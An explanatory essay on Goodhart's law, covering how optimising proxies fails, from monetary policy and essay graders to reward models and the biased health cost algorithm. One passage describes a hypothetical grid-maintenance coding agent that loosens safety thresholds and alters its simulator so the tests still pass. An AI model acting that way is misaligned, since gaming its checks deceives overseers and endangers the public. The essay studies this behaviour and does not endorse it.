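# Optimising for the wrong objective at scale: how one system used on a whole population can entrench a proxy goal

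## What does it mean for one system to optimise the wrong objective?

A system optimises the wrong objective when the quantity it is built to increase is not what its owners want more of. Most digital systems run this risk, because software can optimise only what it can measure, and people can rarely measure directly what they want from a school, a clinic or a news feed. Designers therefore pick a number that usually rises with what they want, and build the system to increase it. Problems start when the number stops tracking what they want, and spread when one organisation gives the same system to everybody.

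Suppose an education ministry gives every school in a country the same mathematics tutoring program. The ministry's goal is for pupils to understand mathematics. A goal is what the people responsible for a system want it to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. Understanding is slow to appear and expensive to test, so the company that makes the program counts completed exercises instead. The count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Once engineers tune the program to raise the count, it also becomes the program's objective. An objective is almost always a proxy, but many proxies never become objectives. For example, a head teacher who glances at the count once a term is using it only as a proxy.

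At first the count is a good proxy, because pupils who finish more exercises have usually practised and understood more. Then the program begins to vary which exercise comes next, how hard it is and how soon a hint appears, and it keeps whatever raises the weekly count. Some early changes help everyone, such as dropping an exercise with a misprint that made pupils give up. When improvements of that sort run out, the program can raise the count just as well by setting shorter exercises, going back to last year's topics and giving hints that reveal the answer instead of making the pupil think. Even with no fault in the code, the average pupil might go from 30 exercises a week to 80 and learn less than before.

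Optimisation pressure is how hard a system searches for whatever scores highest on its objective. A program that tries thousands of variations every night on a million pupils puts far more pressure on the count than a company that compares two page layouts once a year, and will find the giveaway hint much sooner.

The ministry has chosen uniform deployment, which means using the same program, with the same objective, for the whole population, even though pupils differ. A girl who already knows fractions gets more fractions exercises because she finishes them quickly. A boy who likes to spend an hour on one hard problem appears to be struggling, so the program moves him to easier work. Another pupil had given up on mathematics, and the short, easy exercises bring her back. For her, the count is still a decent proxy. The national total has more than doubled, but it does not distinguish between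 these three cases.

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so many of them targeted a measure of the money supply that had moved steadily with national income, and hence with prices. By 1975 these relationships had broken down in many countries, as Charles Goodhart recalls in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2015). The oil shock and a property boom and bust explained part of the failure, but Goodhart was struck that it seemed worst for whichever measure a country had chosen as its target.

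In a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, lists his *Problems of Monetary Management* as the first paper to refer to Goodhart's law. Goodhart later described the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis. His modesty is fair, because some disappointment would have followed even without any pressure. The banks had picked the measure with the steadiest record, and the best record in a group is usually due partly to luck.

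Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, had reached a similar view from different material. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) claimed that the more heavily people rely on a social indicator, such as a crime rate or test score, to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. These claims are now known as Campbell's law. Campbell had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, before the Sydney conference, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that his law arguably came first.

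Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but his anecdotes are detailed. In Texarkana, in the southern United States, an experimental scheme paid contractors according to how much each pupil's test scores rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to items on the final test, and defended this by arguing that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. The proxy had almost completely replaced the goal. Campbell also described police forces whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some he had not committed.

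Campbell compares votes with census returns in Chicago. People distrusted the vote count despite the elaborate precautions protecting it, but trusted the census, which had very few. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while census figures had until recently decided very little. On his account, a number's reliability depends more on the reward for falsifying it than on how easy it is to falsify.

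The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities. Strathern was drawing on Keith Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), which gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Both versions are more absolute than Goodhart's original, in which regularities only "tend to" collapse, and neither mentions the damage to the activity itself that worried Campbell. Most writers now use "Goodhart's law" to mean the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the goal once people use it as a target.

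The law applies especially to software built with machine learning. Developers fit a program to data instead of writing its rules by hand, adjusting it until some score is as good as possible. A central bank had to decide to turn an indicator into a target, but in machine learning the measure is the target from the outset, as *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) points out.

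Goodhart returned to the subject nearly fifty years later in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). The paper models a statistician who fits a scoring formula, such as a lender's credit score, to unaltered past records and then publishes it. Each person in the next group can alter their own record, and does so until the burden of altering it further outweighs the benefit. All else equal, they alter most whatever the formula weights most heavily. If the statistician keeps using the old formula, the predictions will be too favourable for everyone. The distortion in this model comes from the people being assessed, whereas in the tutoring example it comes from the program's own search, even if no pupil is trying to fool anyone.

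### Three problems that look similar

Random error is the easiest to distinguish from the effects of a wrong objective. A tired examiner marks some scripts too high and others too low, and over many scripts the mistakes largely cancel. Mistakes from a wrong objective lean in one direction, and more data does not shrink them. Thomas and Uminsky describe a 2017 study in which Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for the items in a patient's medical record that best predicted a later stroke. Several of the strongest predictors made no medical sense, including accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies.

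This happened because the records showed who had gone to a doctor, received the right tests and been given a billing code for stroke, rather than who had suffered a stroke. Insurance, time off work, childcare and biased diagnosis all affect who gets that far, so the model had largely picked out people who use a lot of health care. Even a version that predicted every billing code correctly would miss people who have a stroke and never reach a hospital.

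Unrepresentative data and a wrong objective are different faults that need different fixes. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes a hypothetical engineer whose smile detector misses too many smiling women. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her co-worker has a program that predicts how suitable job candidates are, and it rates few women as suitable. He also collects more data on women, but the program's ratings do not change. The program learned from human assessors' ratings of past candidates, which were a proxy for ability that undervalued women. More records of the same kind only teach it to reproduce the assessors' ratings more exactly. People usually diagnose both faults as "biased data", and an organisation that accepts this diagnosis may spend years collecting data that does not fix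 the problem.

Deliberate misuse is harder to separate from a wrong objective. In clear cases of misuse, someone uses a sound tool for a bad purpose, and stopping that person ends the problem. A system can have a wrong objective without anyone having bad intentions. In the tutoring example, the ministry, the company and the teachers may all be acting in good faith. But each problem can encourage the other. The American bank Wells Fargo treated cross-selling, which means selling more products to existing customers, as a measure of lasting customer relationships, and pressed its staff hard to increase it. According to Thomas and Uminsky's summary, staff opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts without customers' consent. The fraud was deliberate, but dismissing the people who committed it would still have left their replacements with the same measure and the same pressure.

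### Four ingredients

A poor proxy becomes a lasting problem for a whole population when four conditions hold: the proxy differs from the goal, there is pressure to optimise the proxy, one objective is applied to many kinds of people, and its effects make it hard to remove. Automatic essay grading, which was in use in at least 22 American states by 2020 according to Thomas and Uminsky, shows at least the beginnings of all four.

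The software mainly scores sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and subject-verb agreement, and it cannot assess creativity or much else that makes an essay worth reading. Every system that relies on a measure has some gap between that measure and its goal, and the gap alone need not do harm. When pupils write as they normally would, those who use long words and spell correctly probably do tend to write better essays.

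Optimisation pressure opens a gap between a proxy and the goal it stands for. Automated essay graders give high scores to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words, so a pupil who learns what the software counts can raise the score without writing any better. Manheim and Garrabrant tie the size of the effect to how much power goes into optimising the proxy. They sort the proxy's failures into four kinds, according to whether noise, extreme values, the controller's own intervention or other people's aims break its link to the goal. Optimising a proxy does not always do harm, however. *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes recent attempts to separate mathematically the cases in which it serves the goal from those in which it damages it.

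A proxy used in a single objective can also mean different things for different people. The software gave essays by students from mainland China higher marks than expert human graders did, possibly because some of those students had memorised passages in advance. For them, length and vocabulary were weaker evidence of writing skill than for others. Suresh and Guttag similarly argue that one predictive model is unlikely to suit all groups when they differ in how the inputs relate to the outcome.

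The remaining ingredient is feedback over time. Suresh and Guttag describe building such systems as a cycle, in which decisions influenced by a model change the world that supplies the next round of data. If schools teach pupils to write for the grader, the essays used to train the next grader will contain more of what the old one rewards and little that contradicts it. Entrenchment is this whole process, in which a proxy becomes harder to notice, question or replace the longer people use it. Habit also contributes. Campbell complained that Americans lose interest in evaluating a policy once they have chosen it.

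### Why software differs from a rule that officials apply

Long before they had computers, governments set crude targets that affected large numbers of people. In the 2000s, England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled operations to move staff into the emergency department. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Thomas and Uminsky report that 90 per cent of patients were seen within four hours according to official figures, but only 69 per cent of patients surveyed said they had been seen in that time.

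Many people apply a rule of this sort, and they apply it differently. That freedom let managers use stretchers to game the target, but it also offers some protection. One hospital may quietly ignore a target that is hurting its patients, and an inspector can then see the target's effect by comparing that hospital with its neighbours. Software removes most of this variation. It is easy to copy, and every copy behaves exactly like the original, so the tutoring program offers the giveaway hint in every school at once, leaving no school without it for comparison.

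Local staff may also have no power to override the program. A teacher who sees that the boy with the hard problem is thriving can tell him so, but cannot change what the program counts. This can harm the staff themselves. Thomas and Uminsky note that after cheating scandals over test scores in several American states, honest teachers risked penalties or dismissal because pupils who arrived with inflated scores fell back to ordinary ones in their classes. A formula that compares last year's score with this year's cannot take the reason for the drop into account, even if a colleague might have guessed it.

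Identical copies have one advantage over a thousand officials: a single correction reaches all of them. The ministry could replace the exercise count with a better measure in every school overnight. But it would first have to learn that something was wrong, which is hard to notice while the count is rising in every school.

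## Why does a good measure fail when it is optimised?

In the tutoring example, the exercise count stopped tracking understanding once the program began optimising for high counts. Optimisation can break a proxy in several ways, some far more damaging than others. An organisation may get half the improvement it expected, or it may end up worse off than when it started.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant call their four kinds of failure regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional failure happens when something is chosen by a noisy score. Suppose the company tries a hundred versions of its program, each in a different school, and keeps the one with the highest count. That version is probably better than average, but it probably also went to a school with unusually keen pupils, so its count overstates how good it is. Every inexact measure has this problem, so it is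 the most basic of the four.

Extremal failure occurs when optimisation takes a proxy beyond the range in which people learned to trust it. Among pupils who do 10 to 40 exercises a week, those who do more may well understand more, but a pupil who does 80 has little time to think about any of them. Sometimes the original relationship was only an approximation, as when a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve. In other cases the relationship itself changes past a certain point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows. Anyone who predicts damage from its readings will underestimate it in the worst storms.

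Noise and extreme values can mislead someone who only picks from existing options, but causal failure requires an intervention that changes the connection between proxy and goal. An energy company may use a good model of wind speeds to choose a windy valley, then build so many windmills there that they slow the wind and make the model wrong. A more blatant case is a teacher who alters pupils' marks, which raises the measure without improving learning. The giveaway hint works in much the same way, because it produces a completed exercise without the thinking that completion used to indicate.

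Adversarial failure requires somebody else with aims of their own. In the story behind the term "cobra effect", which may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The Texarkana contractors who taught pupils the test answers are another example. Adversarial failure can also happen without a reward, when someone who knows which measure an official will use arranges matters in advance so that the official's choice suits them.

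### Choosing the best of many noisy options

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose each option has a goal value, which is how good it really is, and a proxy score, which is the goal value plus noise. The goal value and the noise are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody picks the option with the highest proxy score out of 100.

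Each proxy score is the sum of a goal value and noise, so scores vary more than goal values do. The scores' standard deviation is the square root of 2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 3.5. Goal value and noise have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of that score. The winner's goal value is therefore about 1.8.

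| Options searched | Winner's proxy score | Winner's goal value | Goal value if the measure were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

An organisation that searches harder does make real gains, because the goal value keeps rising. But the apparent gain is always twice the real one, so the gap between them grows as the search expands. With a noisier proxy, a smaller share of the gain is real. If the noise has three times the standard deviation of the goal, only a tenth of the winning score is real.

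When the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, the real share equals the variance of the goal divided by the variance of the proxy. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) extend the calculation to errors that are related to the goal. If the goal varies more than the error, the real share falls when errors tend to favour better options and rises when they tend to favour worse ones. In both cases, the goal keeps improving as the search becomes more intensive.

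### When the error has a heavy tail

This fairly reassuring result depends on normal distributions (bell curves). El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also consider other distributions. They write the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy, keep only the top-scoring fraction of options, and calculate the correlation between proxy and goal within that fraction as it shrinks. When both goal and discrepancy are normal, the correlation falls towards zero, sometimes very slowly, but never turns negative. If the discrepancy's standard deviation is a tenth of the goal's, the proxy remains a useful guide until the fraction kept is roughly one option in five thousand billion billion.

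Heavy-tailed discrepancies behave differently. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare only slowly as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition, in which the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth has a heavy tail, but adult height has a light one, since nobody is ten times as tall as average. In a normal distribution, values more than 4 standard deviations above the mean are about 700 times rarer than values more than 2 above, and values more than 8 above are about 50 billion times rarer again. In a power law, the usual example of a heavy tail, doubling the threshold always makes values above it rarer by the same factor, perhaps six.

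Suppose that goal values run from 0 for a worthless option to 1 for a perfect one, that the proxy score is the goal value plus an error that follows a power law, and that only options scoring at least 10 are selected. A perfect option then needs an error of at least 9, and a worthless one needs at least 10. In a power law, the higher a threshold is, the further the values above it exceed it on average. With an exponent of 3.5, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang use in one of their plots, the average excess is two-thirds of the threshold. The perfect options that are selected therefore exceed their threshold by 6 on average and score 16, while the worthless ones exceed theirs by 6.7 and score 16.7, so a higher score among the selected options is evidence of a worse option.

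The same reasoning explains the milder cases. With a normal error, the average excess shrinks as the threshold rises, so better options pass by a wider margin and the correlation stays positive. With an exponential error, which is the boundary case, the average excess is the same at every threshold, so beyond a certain point the correlation is zero and further optimisation neither helps nor harms. If the goal and the error both follow power laws and the goal's tail is sufficiently heavier, the highest scores come mainly from truly exceptional options, and the proxy becomes an excellent guide.

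In the power-law example, optimisation first raises the goal value and then lowers it, but only to the average of all the options, despite the negative correlation among top scorers. When an enormous error decides the winner, the winner's goal value is in effect a random draw. The organisation loses its earlier gains and wastes its effort, but does no worse than if it had chosen at random. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for a wider range of heavy-tailed errors that are independent of the goal.

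Optimising a measure can do worse than choosing at random only if the measure's error is linked to the goal, as it would be if the least scrupulous contractors were also the best at inflating their figures. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, and the goal value of the selected options falls without limit. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors go with low goal values, and optimisation drives the goal to its minimum.

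El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough guide to how selective it is safe to be when errors have heavy tails. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, choosing more narrowly than the top 49 per cent may be counterproductive. With 0.99 the limit is 14 per cent, and choosing the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures would be far too pessimistic if errors were normally distributed. But two proxies can have the same correlation with the goal in ordinary data and very different tails, so a high correlation is weak evidence that a proxy will still track the goal under hard optimisation.

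### What the proxy leaves out

The proxies discussed so far contain the whole goal plus some error, but many proxies leave out part of what people want. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the state of the world by a list of attributes that people value. For an online feed, these might include advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so past some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum possible value. The designer gives the system a fixed proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the system increases the proxy as far as resources allow.

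Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its minimum. To see why, suppose the system has reached its highest possible proxy score while an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Reducing that attribute slightly would not affect the score, and would free resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. The score would then rise, so it cannot have been the highest possible.

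In their feed example, people value the sum of the four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The best feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose that the feed starts with 3 of each, for a total of 12, that no attribute can fall below 0, and that the proxy counts only revenue and quality. The system can first use spare resources to raise both counted attributes to about 6.4 without reducing the others, which brings the total to 18.8. After that, it can raise the proxy only by taking from variety and well-being. This adds another 1.3 points to the proxy but removes all 6 points of variety and well-being. The feed ends with about 7.1 of each counted attribute and a total of 14.1.

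A second theorem gives conditions under which the losses have no limit. Moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible to achieve or arbitrarily bad. At least one attribute that the proxy omits must also have a low enough minimum. Fully optimising any such proxy then pushes the total below any given level.

Some of these assumptions are realistic. People nearly always care about more than a proxy measures, and many systems divide up something scarce, such as a pupil's hour or the top place in a feed. But the model also assumes that reducing any omitted attribute frees resources that can be used to raise the proxy, and many things people value do not compete with a proxy for resources. Pupils who enjoy mathematics may complete more exercises, so a program that raises the number of exercises completed may protect their enjoyment without measuring it.

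Complete optimisation is less realistic, because companies change their measures, run out of ideas, or stop when further gains no longer cover the cost of finding them. The theorems describe only where the process ends, so a ministry could not use them to predict whether the harm would take a month or a century.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts the first theorem but finds two faults with the second. First, it guarantees a loss only when floors are low enough, and floors may be high. In the feed example, the system started at 12, reached 18.8 and finished at 14.1, which was still better than where it began. Second, the theorem excludes any scale of value with a lower limit, but proxies can plainly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

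Neth proposes a simpler condition called Actual Balance. It holds if an attribute the proxy omits is above its floor, and every achievable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Fully optimising the proxy must then leave people worse off than doing nothing. A feed that starts with 5 of each attribute meets the condition, because no feed without variety can reach a total of 20, but a feed that starts with 3 of each does not.

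Actual Balance is close to the conclusion it is used to prove, since the first theorem supplies the only other step. It is useful because people can often judge whether it holds, by asking whether life would be worse than it is now if the thing nobody measures fell as low as it could. Life would clearly be worse if pupils' understanding of mathematics fell that far.

### When optimising a proxy does no harm

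The same mathematics shows that optimisation is safe in some cases. Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the known results for an independent goal and error by the tails of the two distributions.

| Tail of the goal | Tail of the error | Effect of ever harder optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Light | The proxy stays informative and the goal keeps rising |
| Light | Light | The proxy becomes less informative among top scorers, but the goal keeps rising |
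| Light | Heavy | The goal stops improving and may fall back to its average |
| Heavy | Heavy | The effect depends on which tail is heavier |

Majka and El-Mhamdi use "benign" for the case in which both the goal and the error have light tails, as in the worked example with normal noise. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use the word more broadly, for cases in which the goal has a heavier tail than the error. They doubt that general-purpose AI systems will meet this condition. A proxy for everything people want leaves out many things, and the error can grow along any of them. Nobody can check the error's tail, because that would require stating the goal precisely enough to subtract it from the proxy. Maier, Maier and David conclude that strong optimisation could plausibly cause active harm by default.

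That conclusion goes further than the argument supports, since not knowing a tail's shape is not evidence that it is heavy. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, one small and one medium-sized. Reward models learn from human ratings and score a chatbot's answers during its training. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. This suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, however, suspect that feedback between a system and its users can itself produce heavy tails, and they illustrate this feedback with a simulated recommender. Maier and colleagues' more modest claim, that nobody can tell where a proxy will start to fail before reaching that point, is harder to dispute. They infer that developers should limit optimisation in advance.

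A limit of this kind can make a dangerous proxy useful. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its objective is based on few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A highly capable agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would struggle to get a change accepted, let alone cause a disaster.

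Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fully capable agent with a fixed objective of this kind will do worse than an agent that acts without any information, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of detail about what people want. Their main theorem makes the severe assumption that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. They relax this only partly, by letting similar outcomes share a value.

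They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even when the designer can supply very little information, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure does better than the uninformed agent. The proof shows that a suitable level of pressure exists, but doesn't give the designer a practical way to find it.

Another way to avoid harm is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can gain steadily if they regularly update the proxy to count whatever matters most at the time, provided the system moves slowly between updates and does not waste resources. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and its importance, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth suggests instead that people stop optimising as soon as things get worse and then look for a better proxy. They would then need to know only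 whether life is getting better or worse, though that can be hard to tell when harm appears late or has several possible causes.

### Experiments with reward models

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published experiments on how a proxy fails. They used one fixed reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges, and trained other reward models on its output. They then optimised a chatbot's answers against these imperfect proxies. As the chatbot's behaviour moved away from its original behaviour, the gold score first rose with the square root of the distance, then fell after a certain point. They did not find a clear rule for how the result depends on the amount of training data.

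Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply such a rule. Their gold model was much larger than the proxies, and they trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of two answers. For each of 128 new prompts they generated 8,192 answers, let the proxy choose the best from samples of various sizes, and checked the gold score of its choices. The highest gain that each proxy could deliver grew very slowly, roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were proportional to that quantity, a 500-fold increase in data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, would raise it by only about 40 per cent.

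In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the gain from optimising a proxy is limited by the data behind it or the optimisation pressure applied to it, whichever is scarcer. Searching harder without collecting more feedback eventually stops improving the true score and may lower it. They compare this to using noisy comparisons to pick the best of many draws from a normal distribution, which is close to the worked example above. The theory also suggests that developers should increase optimisation only as fast as their feedback can support.

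It is less clear how general the eventual decline is. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a proof that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods that pick the best of several answers. The proof cannot cover every proxy, because when a proxy's error is independent normal noise, the goal value never declines. The experiments are also limited because the gold model is a stand-in for people. They can show how far a proxy drifts from the gold model, but not what the gold model leaves out. Aouad and colleagues have yet to repeat the test with human judges.

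### What wide deployment adds

Uniform deployment increases the pressure on a proxy because it supplies more data, more room for experiments and more money to run them. Some of this is good. A company with a million pupils can test far more versions of its program than a company with a thousand, and in the worked example a search 10,000 times as large nearly doubled the real gain. Averaging a version's exercise count over 10,000 pupils instead of 100 also cuts the random error to a tenth, so the company is less likely to choose a version that was just lucky.

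Neither advantage helps with what the count omits, and precise data can make that problem worse. Nobody could detect in a single school that a slightly more generous hint raises the count by a tenth of a per cent. Across a country the effect is easy to detect, and the program can adopt thousands of such changes, each of which makes the exercises require a little less thinking.

A company with more pupils also has a stronger financial incentive to optimise. If it earns more when the count rises, a 1 per cent increase is worth a thousand times as much with a thousand times as many pupils, while the cost of finding that increase may be much the same. A small company often stops optimising early because it runs out of money or pupils to test on, and its pupils may be better off as a result. A company that serves a whole country can continue for much longer. Neth adds that a failure matters far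 more in a system that operates across the planet than in one person's decisions.

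## Why does the same proxy fail some groups more than others?

The worked examples above mostly assumed that the proxy relates to the goal in the same way for everyone. In a real population, that relationship can differ between groups, as it did with the essay-grading software. A proxy may then track the goal closely across the whole population but be badly misleading for some groups.

### One cutoff, two groups

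Suppose an insurer wants to give extra nursing care to its sickest members. It cannot easily measure how sick each member is, so it uses each member's health care spending from last year. For every dollar a member of group A spends, an equally sick member of group B spends 70 cents, perhaps because the nearest clinic is further away or time off work is harder to get. We can compare the groups by expressing each person's medical need as the amount an equally sick member of A would spend.

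The insurer offers the extra care to anyone who spent at least 10,000 dollars. A member of A reaches that cutoff at a need of 10,000. A member of B reaches it only at a need of about 14,300 (10,000 divided by 0.7), and so has to be 43 per cent sicker. The insurer accepts someone from A with a need of 10,100 and turns away someone from B with a need of 14,000, although it applies the same rule to both.

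Ordinary accuracy checks would not reveal the problem. Within each group, spending ranks members perfectly by need. If one member in ten belongs to group B, and need follows the same exponential distribution in both groups, the correlation between spending and need across all members is 0.99.

Group B does worse relative to group A as the insurer becomes more selective. With an average need of 5,000 dollars in both groups, the cutoff of 10,000 admits 13.5 per cent of A and 5.7 per cent of B. A cutoff of 20,000 admits 1.8 per cent of A and 0.3 per cent of B. Members of A are a little over twice as likely as members of B to get a place under the first cutoff, and more than five times as likely under the second.

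A separate cutoff of 7,000 dollars for B would treat people with equal need the same. The insurer could set it only if it knew who belongs to B and had another measure of need from which to learn the 70-cent figure.

In this example, spending is too low for B by a constant proportion, but a proxy can also be useless within a group. Spending might reflect need perfectly for nine members in ten and, for the remaining tenth, depend entirely on whether they happened to find a doctor. The correlation for the whole membership would still be 0.9 if need and spending had the same average and spread in both groups.

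### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

Many American hospitals and insurers run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to help choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used product. Tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates. SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides on the study, puts this product's share at 70 million.

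The product's developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. The recorded outcome that a system learns to predict is its label, and choosing that outcome is called label choice. Cost was a defensible label because sicker patients generally receive more care, the programmes existed partly to save money, and insurers already record what they pay. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer calls cost "a very efficient way to summarize" a patient's needs. The Society of Actuaries had also compared the ten most widely used products by how well they predicted cost.

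Outside researchers rarely see the workings of a commercial system, but Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, its scores and the outcome it was built to predict. Their data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3 per cent of scores for its programme. It asked the doctors of the other patients in the top 45 per cent to consider enrolling them.

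The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, these patients would have been about equally sick. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, 26 per cent more than the 3.8 for White patients. Measurements and laboratory tests also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. These tests are valuable because a count of diagnoses depends partly on how often somebody sees a doctor.

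The software had almost no racial bias when judged by cost, the outcome it was trained to predict. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. An auditor who compared only predicted and actual costs would have passed the software. The bias became visible only when the patients' health was compared as well.

The bias arose between falling ill and receiving care. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. They had less inpatient surgery and fewer specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and childcare kept some patients from getting care, and that distrust and doctors' prejudices also contributed.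 In a randomised trial they cite, Black patients took up more of the preventive care they were offered when their doctor was Black. Because the difference in spending was real, even a perfect prediction of cost would have ranked Black patients too low.

The researchers simulated a selection without the gap. They repeatedly replaced a White patient above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Black patients' share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 per cent to 46.5 per cent.

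A working system could not make these swaps, because they rely on health records from the year the score is supposed to predict. The researchers therefore also trained three new predictors in the same way but on different labels, using two-thirds of the data, and tested them on the rest. Avoidable costs come from emergency visits and hospital stays. The last three columns describe the patients each predictor placed in its top 3 per cent.

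| Label | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, without any new inputs or a different method of training. The patients selected by the predictor trained on illness had 41 per cent more chronic illness than those selected by the one trained on total cost, but accounted for about a quarter less spending. A hospital that mainly wants to find its most expensive patients would therefore do worse with the illness label. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programmes work mainly by preventing medical emergencies, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Total cost is therefore a doubtful label even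 for saving money.

Doctors had the final say over most places and could have corrected the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that drew patients at random from those with similar scores, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have raised the figure to 26.9 per cent.

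### How far the finding reaches

The main study covers one product, one hospital's patients and two racial groups. The company that makes the product repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

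A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy and, like the stroke records, it probably understates need among people who get the least care. The study also relies on the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients gain most from the programme. A patient with many illnesses that nurses can do little about might gain less than a healthier patient with uncontrolled diabetes, and nobody can tell this from a prediction of illness alone.

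The researchers did not name the product. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) traced it to Optum, a UnitedHealth company, after New York regulators called on UnitedHealth to stop using it or show that there was no problem. The company defended the product. The regulators wrote, in a letter quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, that relying on past spending appeared to favour white patients, who had had better access to care.

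*Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) says that a revision of the algorithm successfully addressed the disparity, but gives no measurements from hospitals that use a revised version. The 84 per cent reduction came from an experiment on stored records, so it does not show which patients now get a nurse.

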